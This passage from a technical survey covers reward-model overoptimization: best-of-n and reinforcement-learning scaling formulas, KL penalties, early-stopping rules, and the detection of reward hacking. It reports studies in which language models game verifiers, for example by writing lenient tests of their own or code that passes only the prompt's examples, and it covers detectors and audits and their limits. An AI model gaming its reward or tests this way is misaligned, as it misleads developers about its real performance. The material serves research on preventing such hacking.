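The weighted sum is 0.50 at n = 1, where every answer has equal weight and the estimate is the plain average. It rises to 0.56 at n = 2, then falls to 0.51 at n = 3, 0.42 at n = 4 and 0.30 at n = 5, where the estimate is the reward of the top answer. Five labels are therefore enough to estimate the reward at every n from 1 to 5. The estimate is unbiased at every n, but near n = N it depends on very few answers, so researchers need either a batch much larger than n or an average over many prompts.

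WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web. Human judges preferred the 175-billion-parameter model's best-of-64 answers to its single answers 68% of the time, and to answers written by human demonstrators 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues predicted these preferences at each n using a second reward model, trained on separate comparisons, as a stand-in for the true reward. Its predictions matched the human judgments well up to n = 64. They expected the predictions to become too optimistic at larger n, because enough selection would exploit the second model's errors too.

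### The fitted curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas describe the gold score if distance is measured as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β·ln d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and the method. A larger α means a faster initial gain, and a larger β means the gain disappears sooner.

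The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β·ln d − β, which is zero when ln d = α/β − 1. At that point the bracket in the formula, α − β·ln d, equals β, so the height is βd.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
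| Gain in gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL divergence at which the gain is gone | 4 times that at the peak | 7.4 times that at the peak |

(The caption to the paper's plot of predicted maximum scores gives α/(2β), which is the location of the peak and not its height.)

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, with a gain of 1.25. By the standard KL formula, this takes about 1,400 samples. The gain is still 1.16 at n = 60,000 and doesn't fall to zero until about 200 billion samples. On a curve like this, choosing n somewhat too large lowers the average reward only slightly, although rare failures might not show up in the average.

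The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The formula predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data, but the evidence comes from one family of models and one set of prompts. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n distances also come from the standard formula, which Beirami and colleagues later showed is only an upper bound.

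Gao and colleagues attribute part of the gold score's shortfall to ordinary noise. Independent, normally distributed errors make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but they cannot explain why it falls. They think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

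### Larger proxies, more data and larger policies

The gold score peaked higher with larger proxies. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every proxy size, and only β fell as proxies grew. Researchers can use these trends to estimate the peak for an untested proxy size.

More training data also helped, but less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which would give a validation loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data helped much less than collecting more. Averaged across proxy sizes, four passes over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

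Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy more than one with 1.2 billion. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The comparison covered only these two sizes, which are too few to establish a trend.

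The formula for reinforcement learning also suggests how much developers could gain by collecting new labels and retraining the proxy during training. If they divide a total distance d into k equal stages and train a new proxy for each, the predicted gain is

R = d · (α − β·ln d + β·ln k)

Four stages would add about 1.4·β·d to the gold score. This prediction assumes that distances add up and that each new proxy has the same coefficients as the first. Gao and colleagues did not test it, and it must fail when the number of stages, k, is very large, because the formula breaks down at short distances.

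### Why KL divergence can't compare methods

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for the same gain in gold score, and it also moved further before the gold score fell. Best-of-n searches only near the starting policy, while each reinforcement learning update builds on the previous one. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence from the starting policy grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

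WebGPT shows the same difference with human judges. People preferred best-of-64's answers to the base model's 68% of the time, with a KL divergence from the base model of at most 3.2 nats. For the reinforcement-learning version, the preference rate was only 58%, with a divergence of about 12 nats. Best-of-64 may have done better partly because it had 64 attempts at finding useful web pages. The reward model was also trained mostly on answers from the base model and from best-of-n, so it may have been more accurate on such answers. Combining the two methods gave little improvement over best-of-n alone.

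A budget of 6 nats can therefore be too loose for best-of-n and unnecessarily strict for reinforcement learning. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning initially needed a larger rise in proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but its gold score later reached a higher peak. In this respect, the proxy score is a better scale for comparing methods, but only if they use the same proxy.

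#### The KL penalty acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, using a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a proxy reward model of the same size. At any given KL divergence from the initial policy, the penalty increased the proxy score but made no measurable difference to the gold score, which developers hope it will improve. Its main effect was to make training settle at a smaller KL divergence.

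A penalized run that settles at 5 nats would thus have about the same gold score as an unpenalized run stopped at 5 nats. The penalized run's proxy score would be higher, so it would overstate the true reward by more. For this reason, the researchers used no penalty in their other experiments.

The researchers warn that the result may depend heavily on their training settings. PPO also discourages each new policy from moving far from a recent one, which slows the growth in KL divergence even without an explicit penalty. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and the researchers did not know why. The experiment shows that a KL penalty does not always improve the trade-off between true reward and KL divergence, though it might under other settings.

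### Replications with newer models

Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model based on Meta's Llama 3.3. Their proxies were Qwen3 models from Alibaba, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The base policy, also a Qwen3 model, wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts that people had sent to a public chatbot-comparison site. These answers gave up to 300,000 comparisons for training the proxies.

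The replication found a rule for data size, which Gao and colleagues could not find. With enough optimization, the gain in gold score grew in proportion to the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. This rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation across proxy sizes, with exact and noisy labels, and for both best-of-n and a policy tilted toward high scores. The theory behind the rule starts from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of 2M answers is expected to be at most σ·√(2 ln 2M) above average, and no way of training a proxy can extract more than that from the data. If the rule holds exactly, increasing the data from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 25%.

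Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied a newer kind of proxy, the generative reward model, which is a language model that reads two answers and writes a verdict on which is better. Their proxy judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and compared short stories. Some gave the verdict directly, while others wrote out their reasoning first. A 32-billion-parameter judge served as the gold model. The researchers trained story-writing policies with an online version of direct preference optimization, in which the current policy writes new pairs of stories and the proxy judge picks the better one.

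In one run, a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters trained a policy of the same size. The policy's gold rating rose to 803 on an Elo scale, the kind used in chess, then fell to 501 by the end of the run. When the judge had not had the extra training, the policy peaked lower but finished slightly higher, at 542. With the direct-verdict judge of the same size, the policy reached 961.

At every size, reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than direct-verdict judges did on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with direct-verdict judges got higher gold ratings. Partly trained reasoning judges also sometimes produced better policies than more accurate, fully trained ones. These results count against using validation accuracy to decide how far a proxy can be optimized. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with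 equal validation loss are equally robust, but all of their proxies had the same design.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing out reasoning, because the two kinds of judge also differed in training method. The gold judge gave direct verdicts, so it may have shared preferences with the direct-verdict proxies. A smaller follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive.

On problems with checkable answers, researchers can measure accuracy directly and don't need a gold model. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) explains best-of-n by comparing the highest scores of correct and incorrect answers. Suppose half of all answers are correct and scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for incorrect ones. Among answers scoring above 0, 63%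 are correct. Above 2 the share is 50%, and above 4 it is under 6%. Correct answers score higher on average, but the highest scores mostly belong to incorrect ones, so accuracy rises with moderate selection and then falls sharply.

The paper derives four patterns of this kind, including steady improvement and reward hacking, and its experiments support the classification. It also proposes a warning test that needs only the proxy scores. The test assumes these scores separate correct and incorrect answers into two recognizable groups, so it is least suitable when the proxy is poor.

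### Tuning the strength of selection

If developers can measure the true reward on a sample, they can look for the amount of selection that maximizes it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* calls this point the hacking threshold. In its simplest example, the true reward of an answer at proxy percentile u is proportional to u¹²·(1 − u), which peaks at about the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top. If we scale this reward to a maximum of 1, the average for the selected answer rises from 0.19 at n = 1 to 0.68 at n = 12, then drops to 0.27 at n = 100 and 0.03 at n = 1,000.

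The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the threshold from a set of answers with both proxy and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles, then looks for the n at which a small further increase leaves the average true reward unchanged. For best-of-n, the condition is

∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + n·ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

where r(u) is the average true reward at percentile u. In the example the solution is √(12 × 13), or about 12.5, and n = 12 and n = 13 are equally good.

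The best-of-n curve can have more than one turning point, although a theorem in the paper states that it has at most one for any bounded true reward. For example, if the true reward is 1 + u − 2u¹⁰ + 3u¹⁰⁰, its average under best-of-n rises from 1.35 at n = 1 to 1.39 at n = 2, falls to 1.12 at n = 20, and rises again to 1.67 at n = 100. The theorem's conclusion does hold if r(u) has at most one turning point. In general, solving the equation may find only one of several peaks, or even a low point, so developers should also inspect the whole curve.

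#### Soft best-of-n and best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-n selects one of n answers, each with probability proportional to e^(score/λ), where λ is a second setting that developers choose along with n. When λ is very large, all n answers are nearly equally likely, so the result is close to sampling from the base policy. As λ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. Developers can therefore draw a large batch and still favor high-scoring answers only slightly.

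Best-of-Poisson, the variant with a random number of samples, sets that number to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution, whose mean μ is the method's only setting. Its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average proxy percentile. Soft best-of-n keeps the likelihood-ratio cap of n, because it still returns one of n base draws. For best-of-Poisson the cap is μ + 1, the average number of draws.

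The first experiment used 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, written by a small open Pythia model. The researchers used a reward model's scores as the true reward and built a proxy that matched them except at the top, where they reversed the relationship. Even with only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n with the best λ had an expected true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. This confirms that tuning λ works when researchers know how the proxy fails, as they did here because they had built in the failure.

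A second experiment used trained proxies. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy generated 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, and a reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold model. The researchers trained much smaller proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, with noise in either none or 25% of the labels. They repeated each training run four times.

Overoptimization was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less data. In runs where the gold score rose and then fell, soft best-of-n with a suitable λ reached about the same peak as ordinary best-of-n, then stayed nearly level as n grew. In some runs the gold score fell from the start, so the best choice was n = 1. In others it fell or stayed flat at first and rose only at large n, which the researchers call reward grokking. A developer who measured only small n could not tell such a proxy from a useless one.

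All of this tuning requires true-reward scores. The researchers suggest a one-time calibration with a stronger but more expensive judge, though the chosen setting would then reflect that judge's errors. The calibration may also become outdated if the prompts or the base model change.

Results from robotics are less encouraging. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. As n grew, selection increasingly favoured actions whose predicted scores were too high. The researchers then fixed n at 75 and tried four strengths of soft selection on 60 test cases, with ten repetitions of each. No strength gave both the most safe task completions and the fewest safety violations under every type of scoring error, and the researchers describe the benefit of soft selection as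 modest.

### Penalizing atypical answers

Instead of selecting less strongly, developers can lower the scores of answers that the proxy is likely to misjudge. *From Curiosity to Caution* does this with a second network that learns what typical answers look like. The method, called caution, has four steps:

1. Sample answers from the base model on training prompts. These answers need no labels.
2. Run the reward model on each answer and record the activations at one of its layers.
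3. Train a smaller network to predict those activations from the prompt and answer.
4. When selecting among new answers, subtract a multiple of the network's squared prediction error from the reward model's score.

The small network predicts well on answers like those it was trained on and badly on unusual ones, so a large error means the reward model may be unreliable on that answer. This takes about as much extra computation as scoring each answer a second time.

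The researchers tested caution with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, for n up to 512. The true reward was whether the final answer was correct. They trained the small network only on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, but also tested it on MATH-500, which has harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

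| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both combined | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. The paper describes accuracy there as improving steadily with n, but these figures include a drop of 1.5 points. On the two harder sets, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model gave the best results. So caution made selection more robust on those sets, but including the reward model in the combined score still gave worse results than ignoring it.

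Accuracy depends heavily on what the small network learns to predict. When the researchers trained it to predict the outputs of a random network instead of the reward model's activations, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution at the same penalty strength. More powerful predictors also did slightly worse, apparently because they could reconstruct unusual answers as well as typical ones.

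Part of the penalty's benefit may come from catching formatting errors. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model's top choice out of 1,000 answers was long, wrong and missing the final line that the prompt asked for. The penalty moved it to 996th place. A missing final line is easy to detect as atypical. The method offers less protection against a wrong answer that looks normal, and it could reject an unusual but excellent one. The tests covered only one small base model and only tasks with checkable answers.

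The researchers argue that limits on the whole distribution, such as the chi-squared penalty in Huang and colleagues' inference-time pessimism, are too conservative because they treat all unusual answers alike. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* concedes that its provably safe variant may also be too conservative in practice. Caution keeps more of the gains from selection but lacks a comparable guarantee. Its theorem covers a simplified setting with linear rewards and needs strong assumptions about both networks.

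### What a gold reward model cannot show about human judgment

Gold-model experiments measure how far a proxy departs from the model that supplied its labels, but not how far that model departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study. The unmeasured gap includes cases in which human judges choose an answer that only appears to do what they asked.

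A gold model is also a trained network, and strong selection can push it beyond its training data. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate long or confident answers, selection will raise both scores while people's opinion of the answers falls. The measured peak will then come too late, or there may be no peak. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may have correlated errors. In their riddle example, the gold model scored the pothole answer above "a sponge", even though most people would consider "a sponge" correct. If gold scores are treated as the truth, the change from sponge to pothole counts as an improvement.

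The gold judge of Raychev and colleagues agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. The researchers point out that this does not show the judge is reliable on stories from heavily optimized policies, the ones that matter for overoptimization. Votes also differ from careful judgments of quality. Gold labels are usually perfectly consistent, whereas people disagree with one another and change their minds. Adding random errors to the labels imitates some of this inconsistency, but not people's systematic mistakes.

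The human evaluations of WebGPT provide a direct check, but only up to n = 64, or 3.2 nats. Most of the declines in gold-model studies occur beyond that, so there is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the exact number of nats at which human approval would peak.

Gao and colleagues did not expect that their policies could deliberately manipulate a proxy, and they warned that their formulas may fail for models that can. The newer replications don't show whether the formulas hold for such models, because their policies had at most 8 billion parameters and were far less capable than the strongest current models.

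## Early stopping: choosing when to end reinforcement learning

Developers who use best-of-n sampling can label one batch of answers and estimate the true reward at every n. But in reinforcement learning, each checkpoint generates its own answers, so every point on the true-reward curve needs new labels, and developers don't know how the curve will continue past the latest checkpoint. They can measure the true reward during training and stop when it falls, or they can calculate a stopping point from an assumption about how wrong the proxy is.

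### Stopping at the peak of a held-out curve

A rule based on trusted labels has four steps:

1. Set aside some prompts that training never uses.
2. Save a checkpoint at regular intervals and sample its answers to those prompts.
3. Label the answers with the true reward and average the labels.
4. End training once the average has fallen k times in a row, and keep the checkpoint with the highest average.

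*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on simulated training runs. In 60% of the reinforcement-learning runs, the true score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then fell. In the rest, it kept rising. With k = 2 and a measurement after every 15% of training, the rule caught 99% of the overoptimized runs, and 98% of the runs it stopped were overoptimized.

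Simpler rules did much worse. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught only 38% of the overoptimized runs, because the loss levelled off at about the same time in healthy ones. Stopping every run at a fixed point caught all of them but also cut short every healthy reinforcement-learning run. (The paper puts this false-alarm rate at 64.5%, apparently because it also counts other kinds of fine-tuning that the fixed rule never stops.)

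#### Noisy labels

The average of m labels has a standard error of s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of a single label. Halving the noise therefore takes four times as many labels. Zhang and colleagues varied the noise in each measured score, in runs where overoptimization lowered the true score by 0.1 to 0.3:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Share of stopped runs that were overoptimized | Share of overoptimized runs that were stopped |
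|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.03 | 97% | 98% |
| 0.05 | 91% | 89% |
| 0.08 | 85% | 77% |
| 0.12 | 81% | 70% |

Real runs would probably produce more false alarms, because the healthy runs in this simulation kept improving until the end. If the true reward has levelled off and only noise remains, three successive scores will be in descending order one time in six. The chance of at least one such double fall is 52% over six measurements and 97% over 20. A false alarm on a flat curve does little harm, since later checkpoints would have been no better, but it does more harm when the true reward is still rising slowly.

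#### Recognizing the peak too late

The rule stops training only k measurements after the peak. With k = 2 and measurements every 15% of training, a run that peaks at 60% continues to 90%. If developers saved the checkpoint from the peak, the delay wastes computation but doesn't reduce quality. A larger k reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. In the simulation, the rule stopped 93 runs at k = 2, 57 at k = 3 and two at k = 4, because fewer runs had enough measurements left after the peak. Measuring every 5% of training instead of every 15% increased the savings from 10% to 24% of planned computation.

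#### Prompts that peak at different times

A best-of-n system could use a different n for each kind of prompt, but early stopping produces one model for all of them. Suppose the gain in true reward peaks at step 600 for 90% of prompts and at step 200 for the other 10%. If each gain follows a parabola that starts at 0 and peaks at 1, the average gain peaks at step 400. By then the smaller group has lost its entire gain, but this loss isn't visible in the average. Developers can find such groups only by plotting a separate curve for each kind of prompt, and each curve is then based on fewer labels.

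*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much the choice of checkpoint matters. In its experiments on reinforcement learning for reasoning, choosing the best checkpoint for each benchmark raised the average score by 0.52 points over choosing one checkpoint for all of them. Part of that difference is probably luck, because each extra choice is another chance to pick a checkpoint that happened to score well.

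### Why the best checkpoint looks better than it is

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest held-out score is a kind of best-of-n, with the noisy score as the proxy. If all the checkpoints are equally good and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest of 10 scores is expected to be about 1.5 standard errors too high. The expected excess rises to about 1.9 standard errors for 20 scores and 2.5 for 100.

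Suppose 20 checkpoints all answer 80% of questions correctly, and developers grade 400 answers from each. The standard error is 2 percentage points, so the highest score will be almost 84% on average. Using the same questions for every checkpoint reduces this overestimate, because an easy set raises all the scores together. If the errors in the scores have a correlation of 0.75, the overestimate is half as large.

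*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) measured this bias in 75 training runs, each with between 10 and 31 checkpoints. The models learned to imitate example answers to mathematics and common-sense questions. The researchers split the test questions in half and picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half. It beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 percentage points on that half but by only 0.05 points on the other, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

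In the mathematics runs, increasing the validation set from 32 questions to about 300 raised the chosen checkpoint's accuracy on new questions by only 0.32 points, and that checkpoint was still not clearly better than the last one. This is limited evidence against early stopping, because these runs had no proxy reward to exploit and the last checkpoint was usually about as good as any other. When the true reward falls far below its peak, as in the gold-model experiments, the fall can be visible even in a noisy curve. The bias matters most when the apparent gain from stopping is only one or two standard errors.

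The choice of checkpoint also affects published comparisons. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* reports that choosing the best checkpoint, instead of one at a fixed point in training, raised average scores by 1.7 to 2.0 points, and that most papers in its field don't state which rule they used. To avoid this bias, developers need to choose the checkpoint using one set of held-out prompts and report the true reward on another.

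### Stopping with a bound on the proxy's error

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule from a geometric description of reinforcement learning. The rule needs no labels during training, but developers must supply an upper limit on how much the proxy differs from the true reward.

#### Policies as points, rewards as directions

When an agent moves between a finite number of states by taking actions, we can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. Every corner corresponds to a policy that never chooses at random.

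A policy's average reward is the frequency of each state-action pair times its reward, summed over all pairs. A reward function is therefore a direction in the same space, and a policy scores higher the further its point lies in that direction. The proxy and the true reward are two directions separated by an angle θ, which Karwowski and colleagues measure after removing the parts of each reward that no policy can affect. If θ is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

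Steepest-ascent training starts inside the polytope and moves straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if θ is less than 90°. Eventually the path reaches a face, where it turns and follows the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy fastest. It turns again at each further edge or face, and the true reward can start to fall after any of these turns.

Suppose θ, the angle between the proxy and the true reward, is 40°. At first, each unit of distance along the path raises the proxy by 1 and the true reward by cos 40°, or 0.77. The path then hits a face and turns by 60°, directly away from the true reward. The proxy still rises by cos 60°, or 0.5 per unit, but the path is now at 100° to the true reward, which falls by 0.17 per unit. If the face had turned the path by only 30°, the true reward would have kept rising, by 0.34 per unit.

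#### The stopping criterion

Developers don't know which way the true reward points, only that it lies within θ of the proxy. In the worst case the path turns directly away from it, and the true reward falls as soon as the turn and θ add up to more than 90°. This is the same as saying that the cosine of the turn is less than sin θ. The cosine of the turn is also the rate at which the proxy is rising, relative to its rate on a straight path. Training should therefore stop before the first step for which

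proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ · ‖R‖

Here ‖R‖ is the proxy's gain per unit of distance on a straight path. The 60° turn cuts this rate to 50% of ‖R‖. At θ = 40° the threshold is 64% of ‖R‖, so training would end. At θ = 20° the threshold is 34%, so training would continue, which is correct because the true reward would still be rising.

On the steepest path, the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases, so once it falls below the threshold, it stays there. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rule then picks the point on the path with the best worst-case true reward. They also describe how to find the policy with the best worst-case true reward anywhere in the polytope, by subtracting a penalty from the proxy score. The penalty is a multiple of the distance moved at right angles to the proxy's direction.

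The threshold closely resembles the correlation guarantee from *Correlated Proxies*. If the cosine of θ is r, then sin θ is √(1 − r²), which is the factor that multiplies distance from the base distribution in that guarantee. In both results, a less accurate proxy has to rise faster to justify moving further.

Stopping early can also give up true reward. If both rewards are scaled to length 1, Karwowski and colleagues bound the shortfall from the best possible policy:

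shortfall ≤ D − d · cos θ

D is the greatest distance between any two points of the polytope, and d is the distance between the starting and stopping points. The bound is the largest possible gain minus the progress already made. If θ is 20° and d is 80% of D, the shortfall is at most 25% of D. If θ is 60° and d is half of D, the shortfall is at most 75% of D.

#### What the rule cost in experiments

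Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They drew random pairs of reward functions, treated one of each pair as the true reward, and blended the two to make proxies at different angles from the true reward. In 19.3% of 30,400 experiments, stronger optimization of the proxy eventually lowered the true reward, but this never happened with the stopping rule.

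Avoiding every drop was expensive. The table shows how much true reward early stopping lost, averaged over the two training methods in the study.

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid beside a cliff | 44% | 43% |
| Grid with a penalty-free path | 41% | 37% |
| Ordinary grid | 30% | 21% |
| Tree | 21% | 9% |
| Random environment | 10% | 0.1% |

These losses arise because the rule stops as soon as any possible true reward would fall, even though most would still be rising. For the experiments in which the true reward dropped, the researchers fitted a line relating the size of the drop to the loss from stopping. On that line, stopping breaks even at a drop of about 21% of the true reward's full range. For smaller drops, training to the end was better on average, so the researchers recommend the rule for cases where avoiding a decline is essential.

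The experiments also used the exact angle between the two rewards, which developers would have to estimate. Training stops too soon and loses more reward if their estimate is too high, but an estimate that is too low removes the guarantee, and the result can be as bad as full optimization. For a language model, even the distance is impractical to calculate exactly, because every possible piece of text counts as a separate state. The theory is more useful as a warning that further training is more likely to lower the true reward when the proxy gains less and less for each unit of change in the policy.

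### Detecting reward hacking during training

In recent work on language models, researchers often look for reward hacking directly instead of waiting for the average true reward to fall. Much of this work is on programming and mathematics, where the proxy is a program, called a verifier, that accepts or rejects each answer.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied when hacking takes over. They trained small Qwen3 models on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. In one version, a model could earn full reward by writing its own lenient tests, and in the other by writing code that worked only for the examples in the prompt. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step where at least half of the model's attempts were hacks. They recorded 325 runs under 33 training recipes.

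Onset times varied a lot, even between runs that differed only in their random seed. When the researchers used five runs of a recipe to predict the median onset of five more, the average error was 23.5%. Stopping at a step that was safe in one run may therefore be too late in another. Onset tended to come earlier with more attempts per prompt and with training on easy problems first. A model that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach onset sooner.

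They also built a simulator that tracks the probabilities of correct answers, hacks and other failures on each prompt. After fitting it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, they predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model with an error of 11.3%, without training the larger model. They then used the simulator to choose the order of training problems. The chosen orders delayed onset by 97% on average compared with four standard orders, and accuracy just before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms.

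This definition of onset gives a late signal for stopping, since half of the model's attempts are already hacks by then. Stopping earlier requires detecting hacks while they are still rare, and detectors make mistakes. *RH-Detect* (2026) tested language models as detectors on data from eleven public collections. The chance that a model rated a random hack as more suspicious than a random honest attempt ranged from 82% to 96%. The best models did worse on tasks with many steps and tools, which are also the hardest for people to check.

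Such errors make hacking hard to detect while it is still rare. Suppose a detector flags 80% of hacks and 5% of honest attempts. When half of all attempts are hacks, it flags 42.5% of attempts, an obvious increase over the 5% it flags when there are none. When 1% are hacks, it flags 5.75%. Developers would need about 3,400 attempts for that 0.75-point difference to reach two standard errors, and they would need to know the 5% rate precisely.

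*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) directly tests using a reward-hacking detector to decide when to stop training. The researchers trained Llama2-7B against a standard reward model and stopped when the detector, which uses no human labels, indicated reward hacking. GPT-4 judged the results substantially better than those without early stopping, and better than those from training with a KL penalty. Since a KL penalty can itself act like earlier stopping, the advantage over it may depend on the penalty strength the researchers chose.

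Another approach is to monitor the model's activations. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found that signs of reward hacking often appear in the activations before they appear in the finished answer. That could help developers interrupt a single answer. The paper doesn't show that activations would reveal a problem at an earlier training step, and its experiments used only one reward-hacking benchmark.

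### Auditing the verifier's mistakes

All of these detectors rely on some assumption about what hacks look like. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that no detector can work reliably without outside information about correctness. A verifier could give the same verdicts whether all the answers it accepts are correct or some are wrong. Training depends only on those verdicts, so it would produce the same answers, rewards and weight updates in both cases. Any alarm based on that record must therefore go off equally often in both.

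Methods that choose a checkpoint from the training rewards depend on those rewards being accurate. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) ranks checkpoints by their rewards on the training examples where the model is most uncertain. This method matched or beat selection with a validation set, but if the verifier accepts wrong answers, the method counts them as successes.

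Moya and colleagues also show when reward and correctness part ways. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). Suppose p rises from 60% to 70% while q rises from 30% to 45%. The reward has gone up, but correct answers have fallen from 42% to 38.5%. In general, correctness falls when

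p · (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of increase of p)

In one simple simulation, the best stopping point depended on the starting value of q, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. When q started at 10%, correctness improved throughout training. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell. At 50%, it fell from the beginning, so early stopping could do no better than leaving the model untrained.

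Audits, which are trusted checks of answers the verifier has accepted, can help even in that last case. Moya and colleagues use them to make known hacks less likely, and adjust each update so that, to a first approximation, it doesn't slow the growth in accepted answers. They tested this on a small language model that had to replace digits according to a rule, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a wrong answer with the right last two digits. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With audits of every accepted answer, 97.2% were correct, and with audits of a random quarter, 95.2% were. The task had one obvious hack, so a few audits revealed a lot. A model with many different hacks would probably need more audits.

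The effect of repairing a verifier depends on which errors are removed as well as how many. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplication problems with a verifier that also accepted some wrong answers. They compared two repairs to the verifier that removed the same number of errors. One removed a wrong answer that the verifier accepted on every problem, and the other removed errors scattered across different problems. At a low learning rate, final accuracy was 98.7% after removing the shared error and 90.9% after removing the scattered ones. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 percentage points. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so it did not reveal the difference in accuracy.

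This happens because all the problems share the network's weights, so accepting a particular wrong answer on one problem makes it more likely on all of them, and rejecting it makes it less likely. Training therefore tends to suppress an error that is rewarded on only a few problems and can amplify one that is rewarded on most. Li and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some earlier studies found that random verifier errors of up to 20% made almost no difference, while others found that a small amount of hacking grew quickly. Li and colleagues haven't tested the idea on full-sized language models, and in their experiments the learning rate affected whether an error grew or shrank.

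### New labels instead of a final stop

Developers can also resume training after stopping if they first improve the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues sketch a procedure that stops whenever their criterion indicates that the true reward might fall, obtains a more accurate proxy, and continues. They prove that training ends at the best policy for the true reward if each new proxy has a smaller upper bound on its angle from the true reward and these bounds shrink toward zero. Real labels are unlikely to improve a proxy indefinitely, so the procedure's practical value depends on how much a few rounds can improve the policy.

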